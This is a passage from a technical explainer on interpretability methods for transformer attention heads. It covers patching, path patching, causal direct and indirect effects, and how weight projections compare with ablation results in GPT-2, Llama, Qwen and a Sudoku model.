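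Patching can test for one kind of information while leaving the rest in place. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "The Colosseum is in" with its Italian translation, which would locate where the model represents the prompt's language. Replacing it with "The Louvre is in" would instead locate where the model handles the landmark. Neither replacement would identify a head whose output is the same for any landmark in any language.

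*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an experiment on GPT-2 small. The model continued prompts like "The organization estimates that 40-" with another number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% when the researchers replaced the output of head 5.6 with its output on a prompt where random noise had scrambled the number. When they instead used its output on a prompt containing a different number, the rate was 88.0%. They suspect that the head helps to detect a number before the hyphen. If so, its output matters to the prediction but contains little information about which number it is.

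The patching described above, which inserts a clean output into a corrupted run, is called denoising. It tests whether the head's output is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the opposite direction, called noising, inserts a corrupted output into a clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on the head's original output.

Heimersheim and Nanda show how noising and denoising can disagree, using an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron promotes "Prize" if both words are present there. When the corrupted prompt is two random words, noising the head breaks the prediction, but denoising it has no effect because "Peace" is still missing. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, treats an unchanged output after denoising as a sign that the information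 was encoded elsewhere, which would be wrong in this circuit.

The pattern reverses if two heads can each produce the prediction alone, because denoising either one restores the prediction, while noising either one leaves the other to produce it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured both directions for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Restoring name mover 9.9 in a run on unrelated names raised the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it in a normal run lowered the difference by only 0.294. They show that the two measurements agree if the effects of the head and of the rest of the model are additive. The gap also tends to be small when the prompts are similar. The rankings of heads from noising and denoising had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used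 unrelated names.

| Method | What replaces the head's output | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Does the prediction depend on anything the head writes? |
| Mean ablation | Its average over reference prompts | Does it depend on what varies between those prompts? |
| Resample ablation | Its output on other prompts, with the effects averaged | Does it depend on the head having processed this prompt? |
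| Patching (noising) | Its output on a chosen contrasting prompt | Is the information that differs between the prompts necessary here? |
| Patching (denoising) | Its clean output, inserted into the contrasting run | Is that information sufficient to restore the behaviour? |

### Path patching

All these methods let a change in the head spread to every later component, so they measure the size of the head's effect but not the path it takes to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that ordinary patching can't distinguish. In one, head A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens its signal.

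Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate routes like these. Suppose we want to know whether head 8.6 changes where name mover head 9.9 attends. Head 8.6 is the sender, and the query of head 9.9 is the receiver.

1. Run the original prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run a new prompt with unrelated names and save those outputs too.
3. Run the original prompt again, replacing the sender's output with its value from the new prompt. Freeze every other head at its original output, which blocks any route that passes through a third head. Recompute the MLPs and the normalisation.
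4. In that run, record the query that the receiver would now compute.
5. Run the original prompt a final time with only the receiver's query set to the recorded value. Everything after the receiver recomputes normally.

The change in the logit difference in the last run is the sender's effect through that one connection. Wang and colleagues averaged this effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The receiver can also be a head's keys or values, or the final residual stream. When it is the final residual stream, the last run only has to turn the recorded stream into logits.

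Researchers can choose which routes to freeze. Wang and colleagues recompute the MLPs, so a signal that goes from the sender through an MLP to the receiver still counts as part of the connection. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) uses activation patching and path patching to study how models handle plural references. It instead describes restoring all later components to their original values.

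Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of routes. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to the stream. Its output is

$$f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x .$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each route from input to output. Giving each appearance its own copy makes it possible to change one route and leave the others alone:

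$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

To test whether $f_1$ uses what $f_0$ wrote, researchers replace only $x_3$ with a different input. If the output barely changes, that route doesn't matter on these inputs. The number of routes doubles with each added layer, so for a real model they test claims about groups of routes.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

We can write these interventions in the notation of causal inference, where $\text{do}(A = \tilde a)$ means that we set $A$ to the value $\tilde a$, regardless of its usual causes, and let everything that depends on $A$ respond. McGrath and colleagues apply this notation to a transformer by treating the prompt as the outside conditions and every component's output as a variable.

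Let $Y(x)$ be the logit difference on prompt $x$. Let $A$ be the head's output, with original value $a$ and replacement $\tilde a$. Let $M$ stand for the outputs of all other components, with original values $m$. The total effect of the replacement is

$$\text{TE} = Y\big(x \mid \text{do}(A = \tilde a)\big) - Y(x).$$

Every ablation and noising experiment above measures a total effect. The direct effect holds everything else at its original value:

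$$\text{DE} = Y\big(x \mid \text{do}(A = \tilde a,\, M = m)\big) - Y(x).$$

The indirect effect is harder to define. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains that freezing other variables can block every indirect route, but no choice of variables to freeze can block the direct one. The solution is to leave the cause alone and give the intermediate variables the values they would have had if the cause had changed. Pearl's example is a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which in turn affects their recovery. To find the drug's indirect effect, withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. For a head, this means keeping its original output while every other component takes the value $\tilde m$ that it has after the replacement:

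$$\text{IE} = Y\big(x \mid \text{do}(A = a,\, M = \tilde m)\big) - Y(x).$$

McGrath and colleagues' formula takes $\tilde m$ from a run on the alternative prompt. Pearl's version also covers zero ablation, which has no alternative prompt, because it takes $\tilde m$ from the run in which only the head has changed.

A researcher can compute all three effects exactly in a language model, because they can run it on the same prompt as often as necessary and set any of its variables. In medicine, measuring a direct effect of this kind would require testing the same patients with and without the treatment, which is rarely feasible.

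### Why direct logit attribution is a direct effect

The direct effect turns out to be the quantity that direct logit attribution computes. McGrath and colleagues prove this for whole layers, and the same steps work for a single head. With $d = u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$, with $m_c$ for the output of each other component and with $k$ for the constant, the original logit difference is

$$Y(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(a + \sum_c m_c\Big)\cdot d + k .$$

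Now replace $a$ with $\tilde a$, hold every $m_c$ at its original value, and keep the scale $\sigma$ frozen too. The new logit difference is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\tilde a + \sum_c m_c\Big)\cdot d + k .$$

When we subtract the first from the second, the other components and the constant cancel:

$$\text{DE} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(\tilde a - a)\cdot d .$$

For zero ablation, $\tilde a = 0$, which leaves

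$$\text{DE} = -\frac{1}{\sigma}\, a\cdot d = -\,\text{DLA}.$$

The two numbers have the same size but opposite signs because one is the head's contribution and the other is the change caused by removing it. With resample ablation, the replacement also makes a contribution, $\tilde a \cdot d/\sigma$. McGrath and colleagues consider this negligible if the replacement prompts are well chosen, since an unrelated prompt would not be expected to favour "Mary".

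Direct logit attribution measures how much the logits would change if the head's output were removed and nothing else responded, so it is a causal quantity even though it involves no intervention. This isn't true of weight projection, which doesn't use the head's actual output.

The derivation depends on keeping $\sigma$ frozen. A common way to measure a direct effect, used in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, is to swap the component's output in the residual stream just before the final normalisation. No later component can respond, but the normalisation does. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the size of the difference. If the scale changes from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, then, leaving out the constant,

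$$\Delta Y = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right) Y + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\text{DE}.$$

Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so $\sigma'$ is smaller than $\sigma$ and the first term amplifies the model's original logit difference.

### A head that adds 1.0 and whose removal costs 0.1

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference. A later MLP responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.6. A backup head adds 0.3, but only when the first head's output is missing. The rest of the model contributes 3.0, and $\sigma$ stays fixed. The table lists each component's direct contribution to the logit difference in four runs.

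| Component | Original run | Head zeroed, rest frozen | Head zeroed, rest recomputed | Head kept, rest as if it were zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | +1.0 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Later MLP | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup head | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Rest of the model | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| **Logit difference** | **3.4** | **2.4** | **3.3** | **4.3** |
| **Change** | | **−1.0 (direct)** | **−0.1 (total)** | **+0.9 (indirect)** |

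Direct logit attribution gives the head +1.0, but zeroing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.1. Both numbers are correct, and because the logits are a sum of the components' terms, comparing those terms in the original run and the run with the head zeroed accounts for the whole gap of 0.9. The MLP's term rises from −0.6 to 0 because it no longer has the head's output to cancel, which accounts for 0.6 of the gap. The backup head's term rises from 0 to 0.3, which accounts for the remaining 0.3.

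Rushing and Nanda measure this gap by subtracting the change in the head's own term from the change in the logit, here −0.1 − (−1.0) = 0.9. With $\sigma$ fixed, the logit difference is a plain sum, so the subtraction gives the exact indirect effect. For nonlinear systems, Pearl's general rule is that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. The reverse change puts the head back while everything else stays as it was without the head. In the table, this raises the logit difference from 3.3 to 4.3, a direct effect of 1.0, so the rule gives the same total effect as before, 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1.

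The figure of 0.9 combines two different responses. The MLP was already cancelling most of the head's contribution in the original run, whereas the backup head did nothing until the first head was removed. McGrath and colleagues separate the two cases in a toy model whose output is $x + f$, where $x$ is the early component's contribution and $f$ is the later component's response. If $f$ is always $-x$, the output is always zero. If $f$ is normally zero but replaces $x$ when $x$ is removed, the output is always the original value of $x$. Removing the early component has a total effect of zero in both cases, but its contribution reached the output only in the second.

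Path patching can separate the two responses. If neither response depends on the other, sending the change only through the MLP gives +0.6, and sending it only through the backup head gives +0.3. Wang and colleagues' procedure, with the final stream as the receiver, freezes the backup head but lets the MLP recompute, so it gives −0.4. They call this a direct effect, but under the definition above the direct effect is −1.0.

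Near-cancellation also makes attribution patching, a faster substitute for patching, less reliable. Patching every component separately becomes impractical in large models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients. It multiplies the change in each component's output by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that output, which treats the rest of the model as linear. In the example, if the method gets the direct effect right but overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −1.0 + 0.99 = −0.01, a tenth of the true total. A researcher using the estimates to decide which heads to examine would probably skip this one.

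### Why the total effect should be larger

One would expect the total effect of ablating a component to be at least as large as its direct effect. McGrath and colleagues reason that ablation removes the component's own contribution to the logits and may also break later components that depend on it. If no later component reads a head's output, the two effects are equal, apart from changes in the normalisation.

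This reasoning fails when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Pearl discusses a standard example, a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also makes clots more likely, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so it indirectly reduces the risk. A study of the total effect could therefore find little harm even if the pill directly causes clots.

In language models, the expectation seems to hold reasonably well in typical cases but poorly in exceptional ones. Kramár and colleagues measured both effects for components of MLP layers and found a median ratio of direct to total effect of 0.77 among those with any direct effect. But for two of the components that attribution patching had underestimated most, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total. The ratio is 10 in the example of the head and its backup.

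## When does the projection predict the measured effect?

A weight projection predicts what a head will write when it attends to a given token. If the head also affects the logits mostly directly, the projection should predict how removing the head changes the model's answers. Researchers have tested both predictions across all the heads of several models and, in one case, on a single head in great detail.

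### From weights to actual output

Elhelo and Geva ran the broadest test, using a method they call MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS). They assembled word pairs for 20 relations, some factual (country to capital), some grammatical (verb to past tense), some mechanical (word to first letter), and some translations. A head's relation score is the share of pairs for which the second word ranks near the top of the first word's row in $M$.

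To test whether these scores describe what heads do when the model runs, they gave the model prompts such as "This is a document about England". They took each head's output at the last token, multiplied it by the unembedding, and checked whether "London" was among the top tokens. Repeating this for every pair gave each head a second score, based on its output instead of its weights.

In Llama-3.1 8B, the two scores agreed well when each head could attend only to the word itself, with correlations across heads between 0.71 and 0.95 for 16 of the 19 relations Elhelo and Geva could test. Without that restriction, most correlations changed little, but word to last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36 and word to compound (hot to hotdog) from 0.78 to 0.62. Elhelo and Geva interpret these drops as a sign that some heads switch operation depending on the context.

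Without context, the correlations were weakest for work to location (0.44) and product by company (0.46). Some low correlations may arise because no head implements the relation well, and the best head for work to location scored only 0.10. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation for word to homophone was 0.85 even though its best head scored only 0.08.

Context mattered more in Pythia 12B, where letting heads attend normally lowered the correlation for name copying from 0.86 to 0.57. $M$ leaves out attention weights, and it evidently predicts the measured effect better in some models than in others. Splitting a word into several tokens usually did little to lower the correlation, even though $M$ only has rows for single tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the correlation for multi-token words was higher than for single-token words or at most 0.05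 lower.

Both scores use the unembedding to project onto the vocabulary, so a high correlation between them shows that one projection predicts another, but not that the model's answers depend on what the head writes.

### Removing the heads that the weights pick out

Elhelo and Geva tested this by ablation. They gave the model prompts that require a relation, such as "The capital of France is", and zeroed the outputs of the heads with the highest scores for that relation. They removed up to 150 heads (250 in Llama-3.1 70B), stopping earlier if accuracy reached zero. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads in separate runs, and tested the model on other relations with the relation heads removed. The table gives the accuracy of Pythia 12B on five of the relations.

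| Relation | Intact model | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Name copying | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.92 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |

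Removing the heads for capitals left the model unable to name any capital but preserved its other abilities. The effect was less selective for comparatives, where removing the heads also reduced the model's accuracy on other tasks by almost a third. In the Llama-3.1 models, the drops were often smaller, but they exceeded those in both comparisons for 9 of 11 relations.

Huang proposes three requirements for drawing causal conclusions from head ablations. The code must remove only the head, the metric must be continuous and not saturated, and the comparison must use matched controls on data not used to choose the heads. Elhelo and Geva chose their heads without running the model, so they could not have picked heads because they happened to matter on the test prompts. But they used the same word pairs to score the heads and to test the model. They also drew the random heads from the whole model,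 while the relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers. Accuracy is also a saturated metric when the intact model scores 1.00. Removing random heads could have greatly lowered the probability of the copied name without changing any answer.

The experiment zeroed head outputs only at the last position of the prompt. A head can directly affect the prediction only from that position, so the design suits the kind of head that a projection describes well. If a head wrote information at the country's name for later heads to read, the zeroing would have left that output intact.

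In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads passed the threshold for at least one relation, compared with 5 of 1,200 random matrices with the same mean and spread of weights. The scores therefore reflect something the heads learned, not just similarities between embeddings. But they do not describe the other 950 heads, and coverage is again lowest in the early layers.

A high relation score also doesn't mean that a head takes part in a given task. MAPS correctly classified the name movers of GPT-2 small as name copiers, but it also found 25 heads with similar tables that earlier studies had not included in their circuits. These heads might be active on related tasks, or they might rarely attend to names.

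### One head across all kinds of text

McDougall and colleagues' study of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is the most thorough comparison of projection and measured effect for any single head. Earlier work had found that this head lowers the logit of the right answer on narrow tasks, which looked like a defect. McDougall and colleagues argue that it performs copy suppression. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" as the next word. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers the logit for repeating it, which leaves more probability for "war".

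The weights fit this account. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token is among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it. A similar result holds in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. In 78.24% of the cases where the head attended strongly to an earlier token, that token was among the ten most suppressed by the head's direct effect on the logits. The pattern computed from the weights therefore also appears in ordinary text, though somewhat less often.

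The QK circuit fits too. The researchers built a table of attention scores in which each query was a token's unembedding vector, representing the model's prediction, and each key was a token's effective embedding. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head gave its highest score to the token being predicted. The pattern was much weaker when the researchers used effective embeddings for both queries and keys. This counts against the explanation that the head was simply matching similar vectors, which was possible because GPT-2 uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding.

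Whether any of this matters to the model's predictions depends on the route the head's output takes. The researchers ablated different paths from the head and measured the model's loss, which is its average prediction error. Most of the head's effect on the loss went through the direct path to the logits. This is plausible given its position. Head 10.7 is in the eleventh of twelve layers, so only two MLPs and one layer of attention come after it. (Part of the remaining effect runs through a second copy suppression head in the last layer, and is a form of self-repair.)

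To see how much of the head's behaviour the account covers, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. Let $D$ be the current position and $S$ an earlier one, let $r_S = a_{DS}\,x_S W_{OV}$ be what the head writes at $D$ because of $S$, and let $\hat u_S$ be the unembedding vector of the token at $S$, scaled to length one. Their ablation has two parts:

1. Keep $r_S$ only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranks as most likely to come next at $D$. Replace the rest with averages.
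2. Of each remaining $r_S$, keep only the part that lowers the logit of the token at $S$ itself:

$$\min\big(0,\; r_S\cdot \hat u_S\big)\,\hat u_S .$$

In the example, this preserves the push against "love" that comes from the position of "love", and little else.

They compared the result with a mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect. The measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With $\bar D_{\text{kept}}$ for the average divergence from the original model when only copy suppression remains, and $\bar D_{\text{removed}}$ for the average when the direct effect is gone,

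$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{kept}}}{\bar D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%.$$

The first part of the ablation alone explained 95.2%, and the second alone explained 81.1%. So the account captures which tokens the head responds to better than it captures everything the head writes about them. It also does better where the head matters more, as the figure rose to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the prediction most.

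The 76.9% is a lot for a one-sentence description of one head, but saying that the sentence explains three quarters of the head would be too generous. The baseline removes only the head's direct effect, so the figure doesn't measure what the head does through later components. KL divergence also grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits, so if 23.1% of the original divergence remains, the typical error in the logits is about $\sqrt{0.231}$, or 48%, of the head's full direct effect.

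The ablation also uses the attention weights from the actual run, so it doesn't test the learned weights alone. McDougall and colleagues say they can't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act. A stricter version, which allowed the head's query to depend only on the unembedding vectors of tokens, recovered less of the head's behaviour.

The head seems to do the same job on very different text. In a sample of the completions where it helped the model most, 80% met the researchers' criteria for copy suppression. The head also suppresses copying in repeated sequences of random tokens. The researchers found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in Pythia models.

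### Is it circular to remove heads that favour the answer?

Direct logit attribution is an awkward way to choose heads to ablate because it selects heads whose output raises the logit of the right answer. Removing them should therefore lower that logit, whatever the heads do. Gema and colleagues faced this objection with their retrieval heads, which they rank by contribution to the answer's logit.

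In the NoLiMa benchmark, a question need not share any words with the passage that answers it. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct one. Ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating 50 heads chosen by an older method, which looks for heads that attend to the same token the model then outputs, lowered it only to 0.292. Ablating random heads made little difference. Ablating the top 50 brought the score close to zero in five of the six models tested, and to 0.077 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B.

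To answer the charge of circularity, they ablated the heads at the bottom of the ranking, which they describe as adding just as much to the answer's logit, but from parts of the text outside the relevant passage. The score stayed near the baseline. If removing any answer-favouring heads were enough to ruin performance, removing these should have ruined it too.

This control is sensible but weaker than it looks. The ranking takes a head's contribution from the passage and subtracts its contribution from the other text, adjusted for length. A head can therefore get a very negative score by pushing against the answer when it reads the passage, and removing such a head wouldn't be expected to hurt. The length adjustment makes this a real possibility. With a 12-token passage in a 3,000-token prompt, a head's contribution from outside the passage is multiplied by 12/2,988. A head that contributed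 nothing from the passage would need to add 249 from the rest of the text to score −1, while a head that lowered the answer by 1 from the passage would reach that score with no contribution from the rest.

The other detail is how Gema and colleagues ablated the heads. They replaced each head's query with an average query instead of overwriting its output. This makes the head's attention roughly uniform regardless of the text. A top-ranked head then loses its focus on the passage, but a head that was already drawing on the rest of the text might still produce much the same output.

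Better evidence against circularity comes from tasks that played no part in the ranking. If the top heads simply strengthened whatever answer the model was about to give, removing them should also have damaged arithmetic and recall of well-known facts, but both stayed near their baselines. Removing them did lower Qwen3-8B's score from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a long story. Across six models and these two benchmarks, however, removing the top heads did more damage than removing those chosen by the older method in only 6 of 12 cases.

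Gema and colleagues also tested whether the projection improved their ranking of heads. They ranked heads by attention to the passage alone and kept the rest of the method unchanged. Removing the top 50 heads by attention alone left Qwen3-8B with a score of 0.148, compared with 0.000 for the ranking that used the projection. For Qwen3-32B, the scores were 0.346 and 0.077. Two other models showed little difference, and in Gemma 3 27B attention alone picked the more important heads. Removing 20 heads left that model with a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the ranking that used the projection. The projection therefore helps on average, but for some models attention alone is nearly enough to find the important heads.

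### When the vocabulary fits the task

Projections should work best when a model's tokens correspond to what its heads track. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) studied a model for which this is nearly true. They trained a transformer with eight layers of eight heads to solve Sudoku puzzles. Its vocabulary has 729 tokens for placing a digit, one for each digit in each cell, plus a few for bookkeeping. The model fills 98.4% of cells correctly.

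Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one box of the grid or to a band of rows or columns. The researchers computed direct logit attribution for these heads over 6,400 puzzles. When a head covered a column, it lowered the logits for placing a digit anywhere in that column if the digit was already there, and raised them if it was missing. Each head appeared to enforce the rule against repeated digits in its own part of the grid.

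That makes a prediction about ablation which could easily have failed. Without the head, illegal placements should become more likely in its own region and nowhere else. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages and measured the logits of illegal placements:

| Layer of the head | Region it covers | Change in its own region | Change in a comparable region |
|---|---|---|---|
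| Fourth | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Fifth | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Sixth | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The prediction held for all three heads. Several layers follow them and could have cancelled or reversed their output, but the total effect still had the sign that attribution gave. Three heads out of 64 is a small sample, and the researchers picked them for their specialisation, so the result shows that the two methods can agree in the middle of a network but not how often they do.

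The last MLP in the same model has no later components through which it could act indirectly. It contains 91 neurons that respond when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell. Projecting their output weights onto the vocabulary shows that such a neuron raises all nine placements in its cell by 3.00 on average and leaves other cells almost unchanged. When the researchers ablated the neurons for one cell, the logit of the correct placement there fell by 11.4. The projection gives a neuron's effect per unit of activation, whereas the effect of ablation also depends on how strongly the neuron fires, so the projection can give the correct direction of an effect without giving its size. Another cell with only one possible digit gained 0.66 from the ablation, far more than the neurons' weights would suggest. Most of that probably came through the final normalisation.

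### What these heads have in common

Attribution predicts the result of an ablation when the indirect effect is small, or at least has the same sign as the direct effect. For the weight projection to predict it too, the head must also attend to the expected token and read little at that position besides the token's embedding.

Head 10.7 meets these conditions unusually well. It's near the end of the model, it reads and writes information about the identity of single tokens, and the researchers measured its direct path instead of assuming that this path dominates. The heads that MAPS finds are also mostly in the middle and upper layers. They perform operations that can be expressed as pairs of tokens, because MAPS can't find any other kind. The retrieval heads are concentrated in late layers in four of the six models, but in Gemma 3 12B and OLMo-3.1 32B, the highest-scoring groups of heads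 are spread much more widely.

The projection probably predicts the effect better for late heads because fewer components remain that could respond to the head, and because the residual stream is closer to the form it has when the unembedding is applied. The Sudoku heads suggest that the second reason may matter more, since they come earlier but what they write matches the vocabulary almost perfectly. The Sudoku model's unembedding vectors are similar for tokens that share a row, a column, a box or a digit, whereas English has no such arrangement for most of what a language model has to keep track of.

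A researcher still can't know in advance whether a projection will be accurate for a particular head. The head's depth is easy to check, but only an intervention can show that most of its effect on the output is direct.

### What removing a group leaves open

The copy suppression study and the Sudoku study removed heads one at a time. The MAPS study removed up to 250 at once and the retrieval study up to 50, and both measured the effect on the accuracy or quality of the model's answers. A large drop shows that at least some of the removed heads contributed, but not that all of them did.

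Suppose four heads each add 1 to a logit difference, a fifth adds nothing, and the rest of the model subtracts 1. The logit difference is 3, so the model answers correctly. Removing all five heads leaves −1, which makes the answer wrong. Removing any one head leaves 2 or 3, so the answer stays correct. Measuring accuracy after removing one head at a time therefore doesn't distinguish the fifth head from the four that contribute.

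Testing heads one at a time can lead to the opposite mistake, because heads that can replace each other all look unimportant. Elhelo and Geva's ablations are particularly open to the first mistake, because any head with a relation score above zero could be removed, although they require a score of 15% before saying that a head implements a relation.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by how much their direct contribution changes between two kinds of prompt, and sums the changes over a group. It doesn't treat the sum as the true effect of intervening, since normalisation and later components can respond nonlinearly. The paper also notes that if patching in the outputs of a group of heads restores a behaviour, those heads may not be sufficient by themselves, because every other component of the model is still running.

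Gema and colleagues patched every head of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B individually, inserting its output from a run with the relevant passage into a run where the passage was missing or scrambled. Attribution and patching both favoured the upper layers, but their top 10 heads had only 2 in common in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma 3 12B.

Some of the heads that only attribution picked out in Gemma 3 12B were in the first layer. Later layers may cancel what these heads write before it reaches the output, in which case attribution overstates their importance. Or other heads may supply the same information, in which case patching one head at a time understates their importance. Gema and colleagues can't tell which, and conclude that their top heads matter as a group but not necessarily one by one.

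## Which heads matter although their projection shows little?

A head can add almost nothing directly to the logits and still determine the answer by changing what later components do. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the "Mary" prompt, 13 of the 26 heads work mainly by influencing other heads. The researchers found these 13 by tracing the circuit backwards from the output.

### From the logits to the name movers

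Path patching measures a head's effect on one chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues first used the final residual stream as the receiver. Patching name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused the largest drops in the logit difference, while patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

Projection confirms what these five heads do. To compute a copy score, the researchers took the stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV circuit, and applied the final normalisation and the unembedding. The score is the percentage of cases in which that name was among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. When the researchers reversed the sign of the OV circuit, heads 10.7 and 11.10 scored 98%, while an average head scored 12%.

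Since the name movers copy whichever name they attend to, the researchers chose the name movers' queries as the next receiver. They skipped the values, which they already understood, and the keys, because "Mary" appears so early in the prompt that its key probably contains little information about the task.

Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. Patching all four along this route moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The researchers called them S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject of the sentence. They attend from the final "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51.

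### Two signals that no token has to express

The S-inhibition heads write a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, and a position signal, which identifies where that name first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Swapping the first two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", reverses the position signal but leaves the token signal unchanged. Using unrelated names in the same order keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. The table gives the model's logit difference on the original prompts after each replacement.

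| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Let $P$ be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and let $T$ be 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Then the logit difference is roughly

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T,$$

with an average error of 7% of the original value. Reversing the position signal therefore costs more than twice as much as reversing the token signal. With both reversed, the model prefers "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

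The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of the subject. When the researchers put extra text in front of the sentences without changing this distance, the logit difference only changed from 3.56 to 3.57. In the "Mary" prompt, the signal would mean "the same name occurs six tokens earlier", and the vocabulary has no token for that.

The token signal does concern a word, but it needn't raise or lower that word's logit. Call an S-inhibition head's output $a$. Its direct contribution to the logit difference is

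$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,a\cdot(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}).$$

Its effect on how strongly a name mover prefers Mary's position to John's is, ignoring normalisation,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,a\,W_{QK}\,(x_{\text{Mary}} - x_{\text{John}})^{\mathsf T},$$

where $W_{QK}$ belongs to the name mover and the two $x$ vectors are the streams at the two names. The first expression compares $a$ with a direction set by the unembedding, and the second compares it with a direction set by the name mover's QK circuit. Nothing forces these directions to be similar, so the first number can be zero when the second is large.

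Suppose a name mover splits its attention between one "Mary" and one "John", and adds 4 times its attention weight to the logit of each name. With equal attention scores, it adds 2 to each logit and nothing to the logit difference. If an inhibition head lowers the score for "John" by 2, the softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the name mover contributes 3.0 to the logit difference. Direct logit attribution assigns all 3.0 to the name mover and nothing to the inhibition head, even though removing the inhibition head would bring the logit difference back to zero.

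### The same heads on another task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the same kind of circuit in GPT-2 medium and used it to test this mechanism on a different task. The prompt lists three objects of different colours, then asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Three heads that act as inhibition heads on the indirect object task were active here too, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of focusing on the wrong ones.

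The researchers forced these three heads to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 81.5%. The heads that copy colours to the output paid less attention to the wrong ones, by 8.7% on average, and their direct contributions to the logits roughly tripled. One of the inhibition heads, 12.3, also had some direct effect of its own, apparently by writing against the colours it attended to, but too little to explain the improvement. (The token signal may therefore be partly visible in a projection, at least in this model.)

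The researchers had to supply the heads with information about which colours were wrong, so the experiment shows how the heads can affect later attention, not what they normally do on this task. In the unmodified model, removing their influence on the copying heads by patching improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. The heads therefore slightly hurt performance on this task, although they help on another with the same weights and the same projection onto the vocabulary.

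### Induction heads that don't copy

The S-inhibition heads never attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues took these heads' values as the next receiver and found four heads active at the second "John". Two of them, the duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John". The other two, the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the token after the first "John". Induction heads depend on previous token heads, here 2.2 and 4.11, which mark "went" as the token that follows "John".

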